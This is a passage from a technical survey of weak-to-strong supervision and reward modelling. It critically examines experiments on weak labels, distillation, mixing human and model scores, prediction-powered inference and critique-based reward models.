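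| Chess puzzles, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles, OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The first row also shows a weakness of PGR. The student was already far more accurate than its supervisor before any training, so the formula would give the untrained student a PGR of 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measured improvement from the untrained student. By that measure, training on unselected labels recovered 12% of the gain from training on gold labels, and training on trusted labels recovered 96%.

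The benefit was smaller where weak labels already worked well. In mathematics, unselected labels gave the student most of the improvement that gold labels gave, even though the supervisor solved fewer than 5% of the test problems. In chess, the larger Qwen student did better with trusted labels than with gold ones, but mostly because of the puzzles the filter chose, which tended to be easier. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept those puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the gold moves, the student still scored 43.6%.

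The method needs gold labels for a similar task, and it worked poorly when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Gold labels from the new task can also help to set the cut-off. If n checked labels score above a cut-off and a share r of them are wrong, the true error rate is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 20 errors among 500 checked labels, the observed error rate is 4%. Adding a margin of 5.5% gives an upper bound of 9.5% at 95% confidence. As with routing, trying many cut-offs on the same sample makes the chosen one look better than it is.

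### Transferring the improvement instead of the answer

Uzunoğlu and colleagues still trained the student on a weaker model's answers. In on-policy distillation, the student instead writes its own answers, and the teacher model rates each next word or word fragment. The usual method minimises a reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the student's probability for each option and q is the teacher's. If the teacher is split evenly between two options and the student puts all its probability on one, the penalty is only ln 2, or 0.69, whereas ordinary cross-entropy on the teacher's probabilities would be infinite. The student can therefore stay confident where the teacher's probabilities are split. But if the teacher gives the student's choice only a 1% probability, the penalty rises to 4.6, so the loss offers little protection against a confidently wrong teacher.

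Training a model to imitate a weaker one can make it worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. Standard on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%.

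They then transferred only what reinforcement learning had changed in the small model. For each option, they compared the small model's probability before and after that training, and used the log of the ratio as a reward for the student. A penalty with weight α kept the student close to its starting point. In the idealised version, the student's new probability for an answer is proportional to

old student probability × (small model after / small model before)^(1/α).

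Suppose the small model checked its working 20% of the time before reinforcement learning and 40% afterwards, and otherwise answered at once. The student already checks 70% of the time. Copying the small model would lower that to 40%. With α = 1, the new method doubles the weight on checking and multiplies the weight on answering at once by 0.75, so the student checks 86% of the time.

The 7-billion-parameter student reached 63.1% with this method. A 4-billion-parameter student that was already much better than the teacher improved from 72.5% to 77.6%. Each transfer took about four hours on eight A100 processors, compared with about 320 hours on 32 processors for a long run of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model. The ratio was less reliable on text unlike anything the small model would write. Training on responses of up to 6,000 tokens (words or word fragments) gave worse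 results than stopping at 2,000.

The small model's rewards came from checking final answers, so Feng and colleagues did not test learning from mistaken human labels. Their method separates the improvement a teacher gained in training from the teacher's limited ability, but it would not filter out bad rewards. If human raters had rewarded the small model for confident prose, the student would have learned that preference from the ratio.

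### Weak critics that suggest a revision

A supervisor that cannot give the right answer may still notice that an answer is missing a condition. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model comment on a stronger model's answer and let the stronger model revise it. This critic advises the model that wrote the answer, unlike the critics that help a judge reach a verdict.

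With a 3.8-billion-parameter critic, a 14-billion-parameter model improved from 61.6% to 72.1% on a test of following instructions, and from 50.5% to 52.0% on hard science questions. The model had no chance to revise when it worked alone, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt rather than the critique. To test the effect of bad advice, Jin and colleagues looked for a critique of each question that had turned a right answer wrong, and reused it on all 16 of the model's attempts. The model then got at least one attempt right on 83.3% of the science questions, compared with 90.4% when each attempt had its own critique and 83.8% when the model worked alone.

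To make the improvement last without a critic, Jin and colleagues used critique distillation:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model critiques each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer using its critique.
3. The developer keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant.
4. A copy of the strong model that can read the critique acts as the teacher. The student is the same model without the critique, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing the reverse KL divergence.
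5. The updated model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

Average accuracy on following instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. Jin and colleagues picked the best point in training using the same questions they used to report the results, so the 68.7% and 42.7% figures are probably too high.

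A more serious limitation is that step 3 checks revised answers against the correct ones. A developer who has those answers could train on them directly, and Jin and colleagues did not compare critique distillation with direct training. Critique distillation would be more useful for oversight if it worked with an imperfect filter, such as a judge that verifies each critique's claims.

### Human errors may be easier to copy

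The main objection to all these experiments is that human errors may be easier for the student to predict than a weak model's errors. A large language model is trained on enormous amounts of human writing, including our misconceptions, but that training gives it far less reason to learn how a small language model misjudges science questions. In the original experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did, but with human supervisors they could copy more.

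The raters in the earlier example are right on 90% of items and share a misconception about the rest. A student model that always answers correctly matches 90% of their labels, but one that predicts what a rater would say matches all of them. With enough data, ordinary training favours predicting the raters' answers, even if the student has the knowledge to answer correctly.

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version by writing the supervisor's verdict into every question, so the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% (±11 points) with the confidence loss. A real student would have to predict the rater's verdict, so the drop in PGR should be smaller, but we can't infer how much smaller from this test. Goel and colleagues similarly found that students gain less from supervisors whose errors resemble their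 own.

Burns and colleagues also worry that the students may have seen similar questions and correct answers in their original training data. Eliciting that knowledge could be easier than eliciting something no person has written down. The photograph experiment partly eases this concern, because the students were built on image models trained without category labels and still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap.

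Some human errors are unpredictable, such as the retinal graders' disagreements with their own earlier grades, and a student model should filter out many of those. It may still copy misconceptions that labelers share, and the proportion of errors these cause will vary from task to task.

A developer can measure how much a student model copies its supervisor's errors by using ordinary raters as the weak supervisors on a task with expert gold labels. The developer trains one student on the raters' labels and a second copy on the gold labels, with enough answers randomly flipped to match the raters' accuracy. If the second student does much better, the first has probably learned the raters' predictable errors. The developer can confirm this by counting how often each student repeats the raters' wrong answers.

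A student whose answers copy its supervisor's errors may still have learned something useful about the task. Burns and colleagues used gold labels to train simple classifiers on the internal activity of their large models. The classifiers averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models that had first been trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on gold labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had made the right answers easier to extract, so a developer with some gold labels could use those to correct the student afterward.

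## Weighted mixing of human and model signals

A developer who has a human score and an extra signal for every answer can average the two instead of choosing between them. With H for the human score, A for the extra signal and α for a weight between 0 and 1, the mixed score is

S = αH + (1 − α)A.

The human score usually comes from a reward model trained on human labels, since people can't rate every new answer. Rodriguez Dominguez tested the formula alongside his error-floor theorem. His experiments show the arithmetic of mixing but provide little evidence that it helps.

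### When the mix overturns a wrong ranking

Suppose answer G is right and answer B is wrong, but the human score puts B ahead by a gap d. A test gives G a score of 1 and B a score of 0. In the mixed score, the human part favours B by αd and the test favours G by 1 − α. G therefore wins if

d < (1 − α) / α.

If the test gives both answers the same score, the human ranking stands.

Rodriguez Dominguez applied the formula to GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. He paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, all written by a small language model. The last column below follows from the inequality.

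| α | Pairs ranked correctly | Human errors the test can overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 69.6% | None |
| 0.75 | 86.8% | Gaps below 1/3 |
| 0.50 | 98.3% | Gaps below 1 |
| 0.25 | 100% | Gaps below 3 |
| 0.00 | 100% | All |

The test signal is always right here, so adding it to the human score can correct wrong rankings but never create them. The human score alone ranked 30.4% of the pairs wrongly. Lowering α to 0.75 corrected 17.2 percentage points of these errors, which means the human scores in those pairs differed by less than 1/3. Another 11.5 points had gaps between 1/3 and 1, and the last 1.7 had gaps between 1 and 3. The table's values of α therefore depend on the size of this reward model's mistakes and don't carry over to other reward models. If the human scores had been ten times as large, ranking 98.3% of the pairs correctly would have required an α of about 0.09 instead of 0.5.

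The test signal compares a solution's final answer with the known one. The accuracy figures use the same comparison, so the 100% at α = 0 was guaranteed. A developer who already knows the answer to every question doesn't need the human score.

An imperfect test would sometimes overturn a correct human ranking too. The mix follows the test when the human gap is small and the human score when it is large, and the best threshold depends on how reliable the test is. In the usual formula for reward models, a gap of 0.85 means odds of 70 to 30. If a test picks the right answer 90% of the time when it separates two answers, its result counts as a gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, on the same scale. If the two signals err independently, the threshold should be 2.2, which makes α about 0.31. For a test that is right 70% of the time, α should be about 0.54. These values assume that the human gap measures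 the odds of being correct, so a gap that comes from a shared taste for confident prose should get less weight.

### Accuracies below a coin toss

Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on real human choices between pairs of answers. The extra signal was the log-probability that TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, assigned to each answer. With 1,000 training pairs, the best mix beat the human score alone by 0.7 to 5.9 percentage points across the three reward models.

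However, accuracy here means agreement with human choices. The pairs come from a collection that Anthropic released. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) used the same collection and explains that the "chosen" answer in each pair is the one annotators preferred. A model would get a perfect score by matching the annotators every time, so the experiment can't show a model learning more than they knew.

The accuracies are also all below the 50% that guessing would give. The next table shows results for larger training sets, with the human score alone first and the equal mix second.

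| Training pairs | BERT-tiny | DistilRoBERTa | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.3% / 41.1% | 35.5% / 39.5% | 34.9% / 38.4% |
| 4,000 | 41.0% / 40.9% | 40.6% / 40.9% | 39.7% / 40.9% |
| 8,000 | 42.9% / 42.7% | 44.6% / 43.0% | 44.4% / 42.8% |
| 16,000 | 43.7% / 46.1% | 44.1% / 44.7% | 45.7% / 46.5% |

A score that is right 35% of the time on a two-way choice would be right 65% of the time if reversed. Results like these may come from a reversed sign or swapped labels somewhere in the experiment. They also make the gains from mixing hard to interpret, because adding random noise to a backward score moves its accuracy up towards 50%. Such noise could produce even the largest gain, from 39.9% to 45.8%.

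Human-only training beat mixing in four of the twelve comparisons, including all three at 8,000 pairs, although Rodriguez Dominguez writes that mixing matches or exceeds it at every size. The accuracy of human-only training rose by 6 to 11 points between 2,000 and 16,000 pairs, with no sign of the persistent floor he expected.

The extra signal may have dominated the mix. With 4,000 pairs, all three mixed scores were right 40.9% of the time, although the reward models behind them differed. When Rodriguez Dominguez flipped 40% of the human training labels, the mixed accuracy for BERT-tiny hardly changed (45.8% before and 46.2% after). He takes this as robustness to bad labels, but accuracy would also hold steady if the mix barely used the human labels. He also multiplied the extra signal by factors from 0.5 to 2, which is another way of varying α (doubling the signal at α = 0.5 gives the same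 ranking as leaving it alone at α = 1/3). Accuracy moved by less than one point, which he takes as evidence that the gains don't depend on tuning. But if TinyLlama's scores vary far more than the reward model's, none of these settings would change the ranking much.

A synthetic experiment with a known target avoids the problem of human test labels. Its accuracy ranged from 49.3% with the human score alone to 51.3% at α = 0.25, and the extra signal alone reached only 51.0%. The distance between score and target grew sharply with the human weight, from 0.33 to 5.20, but this distance depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect which of two answers scores higher.

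### How scaling can erase a perfect test

The last experiment used HumanEval, a set of programming problems with tests. Each pair contained one program that passed its tests and one that failed, and the human score came from a reward model for style. The test signal alone ranked every pair correctly. The human score alone ranked 48.1% correctly, as did an equal mix of the two signals.

Before mixing, Rodriguez Dominguez converted each signal to z-scores by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. He attributes the failure to this scaling over a batch, which he says removes the test signal's variation within pairs. The arithmetic doesn't support this. If half the programs in a batch pass, the 0/1 signal has an average and standard deviation of 0.5, so a pass becomes +1, a fail becomes −1, and the gap within each pair grows from 1 to 2. If the scaled human scores were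 normally distributed and unrelated to correctness, an equal mix would rank about 92% of pairs correctly.

Scaling the scores within each pair would produce the reported result. Any two different scores would become +1 and −1, however far apart they were. When the human score is right, both signals favour the right program. When it is wrong, each program gets +1 from one signal and −1 from the other, so at α = 0.5 both programs score zero. If the experiment counted ties as errors, the mix would be right as often as the human score alone. At α = 0.49, it would have been right every time.

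A second possible fault is scaling the passing and failing programs in separate batches. Every test score within a batch would then be identical, and subtracting the average would turn them all into zeros. Both explanations are inferences from the reported numbers, and confirming either would require checking the code. The second also fits another result. When Rodriguez Dominguez replaced the test signal with random noise, accuracy stayed about the same as with the human score alone. Scaling within pairs would have created many ties between the human score and the noise, so accuracy should have been much worse.

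Even correct batch scaling makes α hard to interpret. After scaling, a pass and a failure differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of programs that pass. This gap is 2 when half pass and 4.6 when 95% pass, so the test gains influence as the programs improve, even though α stays the same. A developer can avoid this by fixing the scale on a reference sample, then using a few pairs with known answers to check how large a gap in the human signal the extra signal overturns.

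### Weights for a direct prediction

Once the signals share a scale, the best weights depend on what the developer will do with the mixed score. The simplest case is using it directly as a prediction, such as an estimate of an essay's true mark. Let h be the human rater's mean squared error, m the model's, and c the average product of their two errors. Among weights that add up to one, the human weight that minimises the squared error is

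(m − c) / (h + m − 2c).

For more than two signals, the same rule uses the inverse of a matrix of all these averages. Li and Cai trace the rule to 1969 work on combining forecasts.

Suppose h is 4 and m is 9, so the model is the less accurate rater.

| Average product of errors, c | Human weight | Model weight | Error with best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
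| 3 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

If the errors are unrelated, adding the model reduces the squared error from 4 to 2.8. When c reaches 4, adding the model doesn't help, even though the model is sometimes more accurate than the human rater. If c rises above 4, the formula gives the model a negative weight, which is correct in principle but risky when a developer has estimated c from a small sample. Equal weights do worse than the human rater alone in the last two rows.

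These averages require gold labels because they can't be calculated from the disagreement between the raters. The average squared difference between the two ratings is 7 both when h = 4, m = 9 and c = 3 and when h = 9, m = 4 and c = 3, but the two weights should be swapped in the second case.

### Weights for a student that filters errors

When the mixed labels are used to train a student, the weights should be chosen to minimize the student's errors rather than the errors in the labels. As with a single supervisor, the student learns the errors it can represent and averages out the rest. Li and Cai prove that the best weights therefore depend only on the errors the student learns.

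Suppose supervisor P's marks have a squared error of 9, with 8 from the time of day and 1 from essay length. Supervisor Q's marks have a squared error of 4, with 1 from the time of day and 3 from length. The student's input includes the essay's length but not the time of day. If the supervisors' errors are unrelated, the best weights for predicting directly from their marks are 0.31 for P and 0.69 for Q. But the student learns only the length errors, so the best weights for training it are 0.75 for P and 0.25 for Q, even though P is less accurate overall. The student's squared error is 0.75 with these weights and 1.53 with the direct-prediction weights.

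Picking the labels that the student improves on most would leave a larger error than the mix does. The developer would use P alone, and the student would cut P's error from 9 to 1, compared with 0.75 from the mix.

Li and Cai show that weighting supervisors by their individual accuracy can produce an error any number of times larger than the best weighting does. In the construction that proves this, the best achievable error shrinks towards zero while the absolute loss stays bounded, so the ratio between the two errors can be huge even when the absolute loss is modest. Their results cover squared error and students whose predictions are linear in the labels, such as a network in which only the final layer is trained. All their experiments are synthetic. In one, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly and 0.34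 when they were concentrated in certain directions. They leave open how often real supervisors have errors concentrated in this way.

### Two worlds with identical labels

To find the best weights, a developer has to know which errors the student inherits. Li and Cai prove that a developer can't learn this from unlabelled data. They use the same two cases as in their proof that a developer can't tell from misfit whether a student has improved. The best weights in one case are the opposite of those in the other.

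To make their example concrete, suppose essays are equally likely to be long or short, formal or casual, and with or without a joke, all independently. Let u be +1 for a long essay and −1 for a short one, and define z for formality and v for jokes in the same way. Relative to an average mark, the supervisors give

- supervisor 1: 2u + z + v
- supervisor 2: −2u + z − v

The true quality is u/2 + v in the first world and −(u/2 + v) in the second. The student's input includes length and formality but not jokes.

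If supervisor 1 has weight t and supervisor 2 has weight 1 − t, the student learns (4t − 2)u + z. In the first world, it should learn a length effect of +1/2, so 4t − 2 = 1/2 and t = 5/8. In the second world, the effect should be −1/2, so t = 3/8.

With the right weights, the student's squared error is 2. One unit comes from the irrelevant formality bonus, which both supervisors give, and one from the jokes, which the student can't detect. Using the other world's weights raises the error to 3. Equal weights give 2.25 in both worlds, and Li and Cai prove that no method without gold labels can guarantee an expected error below 2.25.

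A few gold labels solve the problem, because the developer needs only one number, the effect of length on true quality. To estimate it, the developer multiplies each gold mark by u and averages the results. With n randomly chosen essays and exact gold marks, the expected extra error is 1/n. Four gold labels do as well as equal weights, and 100 reduce the expected error to 2.01.

More generally, choosing weights for k supervisors requires estimating at most k − 1 numbers, however large the student is. Choosing weights therefore takes far fewer gold labels than training a student from scratch. Suppose training on gold labels alone requires the student to learn the equivalent of 100 numbers, while choosing among four supervisors requires three. If the labels have a noise variance of 1, the student's error after training on n gold labels is roughly 100/n. With the best mix, it is roughly 3/n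 plus whatever error that mix can't remove. If that remaining error is 0.1, mixing gives the lower error up to about 970 gold labels, and training directly on the gold labels is better after that.

Random gold labels can miss rare cases. A random sample of 100 essays has a 37% chance of containing none of a type that makes up 1% of the total. If the supervisors differ mainly on that type, the developer should deliberately collect more of it.

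Some methods replace gold labels with assumptions about how supervisors' errors are related. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) explores doing this with several imperfect measurements. Li and Cai show that with at least three supervisors and a suitable form of independence between their errors, unlabelled data determine everything needed for the weights except one number. But the supervisors' labels can't confirm that independence, because they would be the same if every supervisor shared an additional error and the truth shifted to offset it.

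### Correcting an average with a few trusted labels

Averaging can't remove an error that all the sources share, but gold labels can measure the average size of a model's error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a model's labels on a large set of items with gold labels on a small random sample:

corrected average = model's average on the large set − average of (model label − gold label) on the sample.

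Suppose an AI judge marks 80% of 10,000 answers as accurate. Experts then check a separate random sample of 400. The judge marks 324 of these as accurate (81%) and the experts mark 276 (69%), so the judge's rate is 12 points too high. The corrected estimate for all the answers is 80 − 12 = 68%.

Most of the uncertainty comes from disagreements between the judge and the experts in the sample. If the judge approved 56 answers that the experts rejected and rejected 8 that they approved, the 95% interval is 68% ± 3.8 points. The experts' labels alone would give 69% ± 4.5. Without the judge, the developer would need about 560 expert labels instead of 400 to get the narrower interval. Treating the judge's labels as correct would give a narrow interval around the wrong figure, 80% ± 0.8.

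The calculation can also start from the experts' figure. The judge approved 81% of the sample but 80% of the large set, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier, so the estimate moves down from 69% to 68%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the judge's labels by a weight λ in both the sample and the large set, so the adjustment becomes λ times the one-point difference. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. Any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the judge is biased, so the developer can choose the λ that gives the narrowest interval. Here that is about 0.7, which gives 68.3% ± 3.6.

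The number of gold labels the judge saves depends on the correlation ρ between its labels and the gold labels. If the large set is big enough, the best λ reduces the number of gold labels needed by a fraction ρ². In the example, ρ is about 0.61, so the saving is about 37%. At a correlation of 0.9, it would be 81%. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning how many gold labels to collect, including the case where the model's predictions are uninformative and save none.

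Estimating λ from a very small gold sample can give worse results than using the gold labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that for normally distributed data, the tuned method beats n gold labels alone only if the correlation between gold and model labels is at least 1/√(n − 2). That minimum is 0.2 with 27 gold labels and 0.1 with 102.

The gold sample must also be random, or the developer must know each item's chance of selection and weight the item accordingly. Labels collected through routing violate this condition. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was wrong on 39.5% of the sentences that went to people but on only 12.3% of the full set. A correction based on the routed sentences alone would greatly overstate the AI's error rate.

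### Training on a corrected loss

The correction fixes an average without identifying which labels are wrong. In the example, the developer learns that the judge approves too many answers but still can't tell which of the 10,000 answers the judge should have rejected. But a training loss is also an average over examples, so the same correction can apply to it.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Their corrected loss is

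average loss on AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label),

where the second average covers only pairs that have both labels. Suppose the student gives an 80% probability to people preferring answer A. If the AI label favours B, the loss on that pair is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. If the human label favours A, it is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. Subtracting the difference of 1.39 offsets the average pull of such mistakes across the whole dataset. Xia and colleagues also reweight the human-labelled pairs if their answers came from a different model.

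In most of their tests, they simulated AI labels by randomly flipping 40% of the trusted labels, then restored the trusted labels on 20% of the pairs. They compared their method with ordinary DPO on the mixed labels and with DPO on only trusted labels. The table shows how often a model judged the trained model's output better than a comparison text, except for film reviews, where they used a sentiment classifier instead. The comparison texts differ between tasks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

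| Task | Source of AI errors | Mixed labels | Corrected loss | All trusted labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% | 77% |
| Summaries | Random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 90% |
| Dialogue | Random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% | 92% |
| Dialogue | A weaker model's labels | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% | 60% |

The last row is the most realistic, because a real model's mistakes can be systematic. Xia and colleagues used a small Qwen model as the AI rater and a larger one in place of human raters, and the two agreed on only 62% of pairs. The correction still helped but recovered less of the gap than in the tests with random flips.

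None of these experiments includes a student trained only on the 20% of pairs with trusted labels. The corrected loss might have beaten ordinary DPO only because it gave those labels more influence. When estimating a yes-or-no average, AI labels with 40% random flips would make the unweighted correction worse than trusted labels alone, because the trusted labels have a variance of 0.25 when the two answers are equally common, while the differences between AI and trusted labels have a variance of 0.40. With four times as many AI labels as trusted ones, the best λ would be only about 0.16. Training a language model is more complicated than estimating an average, so this doesn't prove that the AI labels were useless, but it makes the missing comparison important.

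Results from a second method by Xia and colleagues, which estimates preference probabilities directly, support the same conclusion. Giving human labels extra weight improved its performance in every test. On summaries, for example, the win rate rose from 71.7% to 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for trusted labels throughout.

*DeDPO* (2026) applies a similar correction to diffusion models, which many image generators use. It reports much better results than with uncorrected synthetic labels, and results at least as good as with full human labelling.

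### The trusted labels set the target

Prediction-powered inference corrects estimates towards the labels the developer treats as gold. Suppose 64% of the 10,000 answers are accurate and a perfect judge approves exactly those. The experts approve those and another 5% of the answers because they share a misconception, for a total of 69%. The correction then treats the five-point difference as bias in the judge and moves a correct estimate of 64% to 69%.

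The corrected DPO loss has the same property, since its target is human preference. If raters favour confident prose and the AI judge doesn't, the correction fully restores the raters' preference. When ordinary raters are the trusted source, the method can reduce the cost of labelling, but it can't remove the errors the raters share.

The cheap labels in the formula don't have to come from a model. A developer could use ordinary human ratings for the large set and take the trusted labels from expert panels or program tests. The correction would then move the training target away from the raters' shared mistakes, to the extent that the experts or tests avoid them.

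## Combining critiques and judgements in one representation

A weighted mix gives an extra signal the same influence on every answer. This works badly for critiques, because how much an objection matters depends on the answer. For example, "None of these events happened" is a fatal objection to a news report but irrelevant to a short story.

Suppose every report and story is worth 1, except that a report is worth 0 if the critic objects that it is invented. Let c be 1 if the critic raises this objection and 0 if not, and let the score be 1 + w·c, where w is a fixed weight. The right weight is −1 for reports and 0 for stories. If the four cases are equally common, the best single weight is −1/2. Any text that draws the objection then scores 1/2, which is too high for a report and too low for a story.

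A joint embedding can avoid this. A network turns several inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) in one shared space, and a single scorer uses the vectors together. If one of the numbers, f, is 1 for news reports and 0 for stories, the scorer can compute 1 − f·c, which is right in all four cases.

Even with the two vectors side by side, a scorer that only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results still produces a score for the answer plus a score for the critique. It needs at least one step that responds to the combination of answer and critique. Many neural networks use the function max(0, ·) for such steps, and max(0, f + c − 1) equals 1 only when f and c are both 1.

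### Three designs

The simplest design joins the texts before encoding them. A reward model r reads the request x, the answer y and the critique z as one text, and developers train it on human preferences with the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, [y⁺; z⁺]) − r(x, [y⁻; z⁻])).

The plus sign marks the chosen answer and its critique, and the minus sign marks the rejected ones. The network can relate any word of the critique to any word of the answer, so it could learn to check an objection against the sentence it concerns.

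In the second design, one encoder turns the request and answer into a vector u, another turns the critique into a vector v, and a scorer computes g(u, v). Developers can store u and reuse it with many critiques. To bring the vectors into one space, they can train the encoders with a contrastive loss. For answer i in a batch of answers and critiques, this is

lossᵢ = −log [exp(uᵢ·vᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ / τ)].

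The product u·v measures how well two vectors match, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is low when an answer matches its own critique better than the other critiques in the batch. If an answer matches all four critiques in a batch equally well, the loss is ln 4, or about 1.39.

However, a matching critique may still be false. If the batch covers many topics, the encoders can match a critique of a soup recipe to the recipe by topic alone. To teach the encoders to distinguish true critiques from false ones, developers would need to include false critiques of the same recipe and treat them as mismatches.

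The third design uses one shared network with two heads, which are small output layers. The critique head writes a critique z of the answer, and the score head then computes r(x, [y; z]). Training minimises

λ · (critique loss) + (1 − λ) · (preference loss),

where the critique loss is the negative log-probability the model assigns to good critiques, and the choice of λ is a case of the wider problem of training on several objectives. The hope is that learning to explain a flaw also helps the shared network to score it. The experiments below use the first and third designs, so they provide no direct evidence about separate encoders.

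### When critiques improve a reward model

*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott et al., 2024) tested the single-text design on 5,000 human preferences. The reward models were built from three language models, and six models wrote critiques. Command R was in both groups. The table shows accuracy on two sets of test pairs with critiques from the weakest critic, LLaMA2-7B-Chat, and the strongest, GPT-4 Turbo. In the "trick questions", the worse answer is superficially appealing.

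| Starting model | Test | No critiques | Weakest critic | Strongest critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | Trick questions | 64.3% | 49.3% | 70.0% |
| LLaMA2 7B | Reasoning and code | 54.5% | 43.1% | 75.0% |
| Command 35B | Trick questions | 69.3% | 69.5% | 79.6% |
| Command 35B | Reasoning and code | 71.8% | 73.9% | 85.3% |
| Command R 35B | Trick questions | 73.9% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Command R 35B | Reasoning and code | 90.3% | 74.5% | 87.1% |

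Good critiques helped the first two models considerably, but with poor ones the smallest model did no better than guessing on the trick questions. Command R, a version of Command 35B with further training on instructions and preferences, became less accurate with every critic on four of the five test sets. Some critics improved its accuracy on the fifth, the trick questions. Even its own critiques lowered its accuracy on reasoning and code, from 90.3% to 87.9%.

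There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. On ordinary chat, 20 of the 21 reward models scored below 50%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-4 Turbo was also much stronger than the starting models, so the scorer may have improved by copying GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts rather than by using the reasons it gave.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, removed the stronger critic. Their system, Critic-RM, uses the two-headed design, and one 70-billion-parameter Llama model serves as both critic and scorer:

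1. The model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a score from 1 to 10.
2. The developers drop a preference pair unless the chosen answer has the higher average score.
3. The model ranks the remaining critiques, and the developers keep the best two for each answer. In another version, the model summarises the critiques instead.
4. Training concentrates on writing critiques first, then shifts towards predicting preferences.

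On RewardBench, a collection of test pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, Critic-RM was right 90.5% of the time. A standard reward model trained on the same preference data scored 86.4%, the original Llama model acting as a judge scored 84.0%, and a reimplementation of Ye and colleagues' design scored 87.3%. The gain over the standard reward model was 4.1 percentage points, which Yu and colleagues report as a relative gain of 4.7%. On three other collections of test pairs, this gain ranged from 1.1 to 4.6 points. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised accuracy on RewardBench only to 91.0%.

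The filter in step 2 makes these gains harder to interpret. Critic-RM did poorly without it, so part of the benefit may come from cleaner data rather than from reading critiques. The filter removes some pairs that people mislabelled, but it also removes pairs where people were right and the model was wrong, which are the ones the model could learn the most from. If the model and the raters share a misconception, the pair stays in the data along with critiques that support the wrong label.

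### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Some reward models, called generative reward models, write a critique of two answers and then name the better one instead of giving a score. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning, rewarding every verdict that matches the human label. A model that guesses will be right half the time, and when it is, this training reinforces whatever critique it wrote before the guess.

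In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by comparing the models' critiques with human ones. They classed 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts as having flawed critiques, and 44% of the correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. In one example, a model comparing two accounts of the French Revolution chose the right one for its "better structure" and called both accurate, while the human critique pointed out historical errors in the rejected account.

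Their remedy gives a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a correct verdict, and 1 plus a bonus λ for a correct verdict whose critique agrees well enough with the human one. Another language model extracts the main arguments from both critiques and measures their overlap with an F1 score, which must exceed 0.5 to earn the bonus. For pairs without a human critique, a second reward model takes the answers and the generated critique as one text and predicts the reward. Wang and colleagues kept retraining this second model because its accuracy declined as the first model's critiques changed.

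The bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper reports 64.8% instead of 63.4%, but that average leaves out one of the seven. Giving the bonus only on pairs with human critiques led to worse results than giving no bonus, which Wang and colleagues attribute to conflicting rewards.

A single bonus tells the model little about which argument it missed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, therefore turn human critiques into lists of specific points. A rubric writer reads the two answers and lists one to five claims that a good critique should make, such as "Answer B's multiplication is wrong". A verifier then labels each claim as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With m, u and e as the numbers of each, the quality score is

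q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e),

and a correct verdict earns 1 + 0.5q. A critique with two matched claims, one missing and one incorrect has a q of 4/7, so the reward is about 1.29. Contradicting a claim costs more than leaving it out.

The same labels help when all eight of the model's attempts at a pair choose the wrong answer, because the model would otherwise learn nothing from that pair. The model sees which claims it missed or got wrong in one attempt, but not which answer people preferred, and then revises that attempt. If the revision reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the original attempt, and training makes the model more likely to write it without help.

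### How much the human critiques contribute

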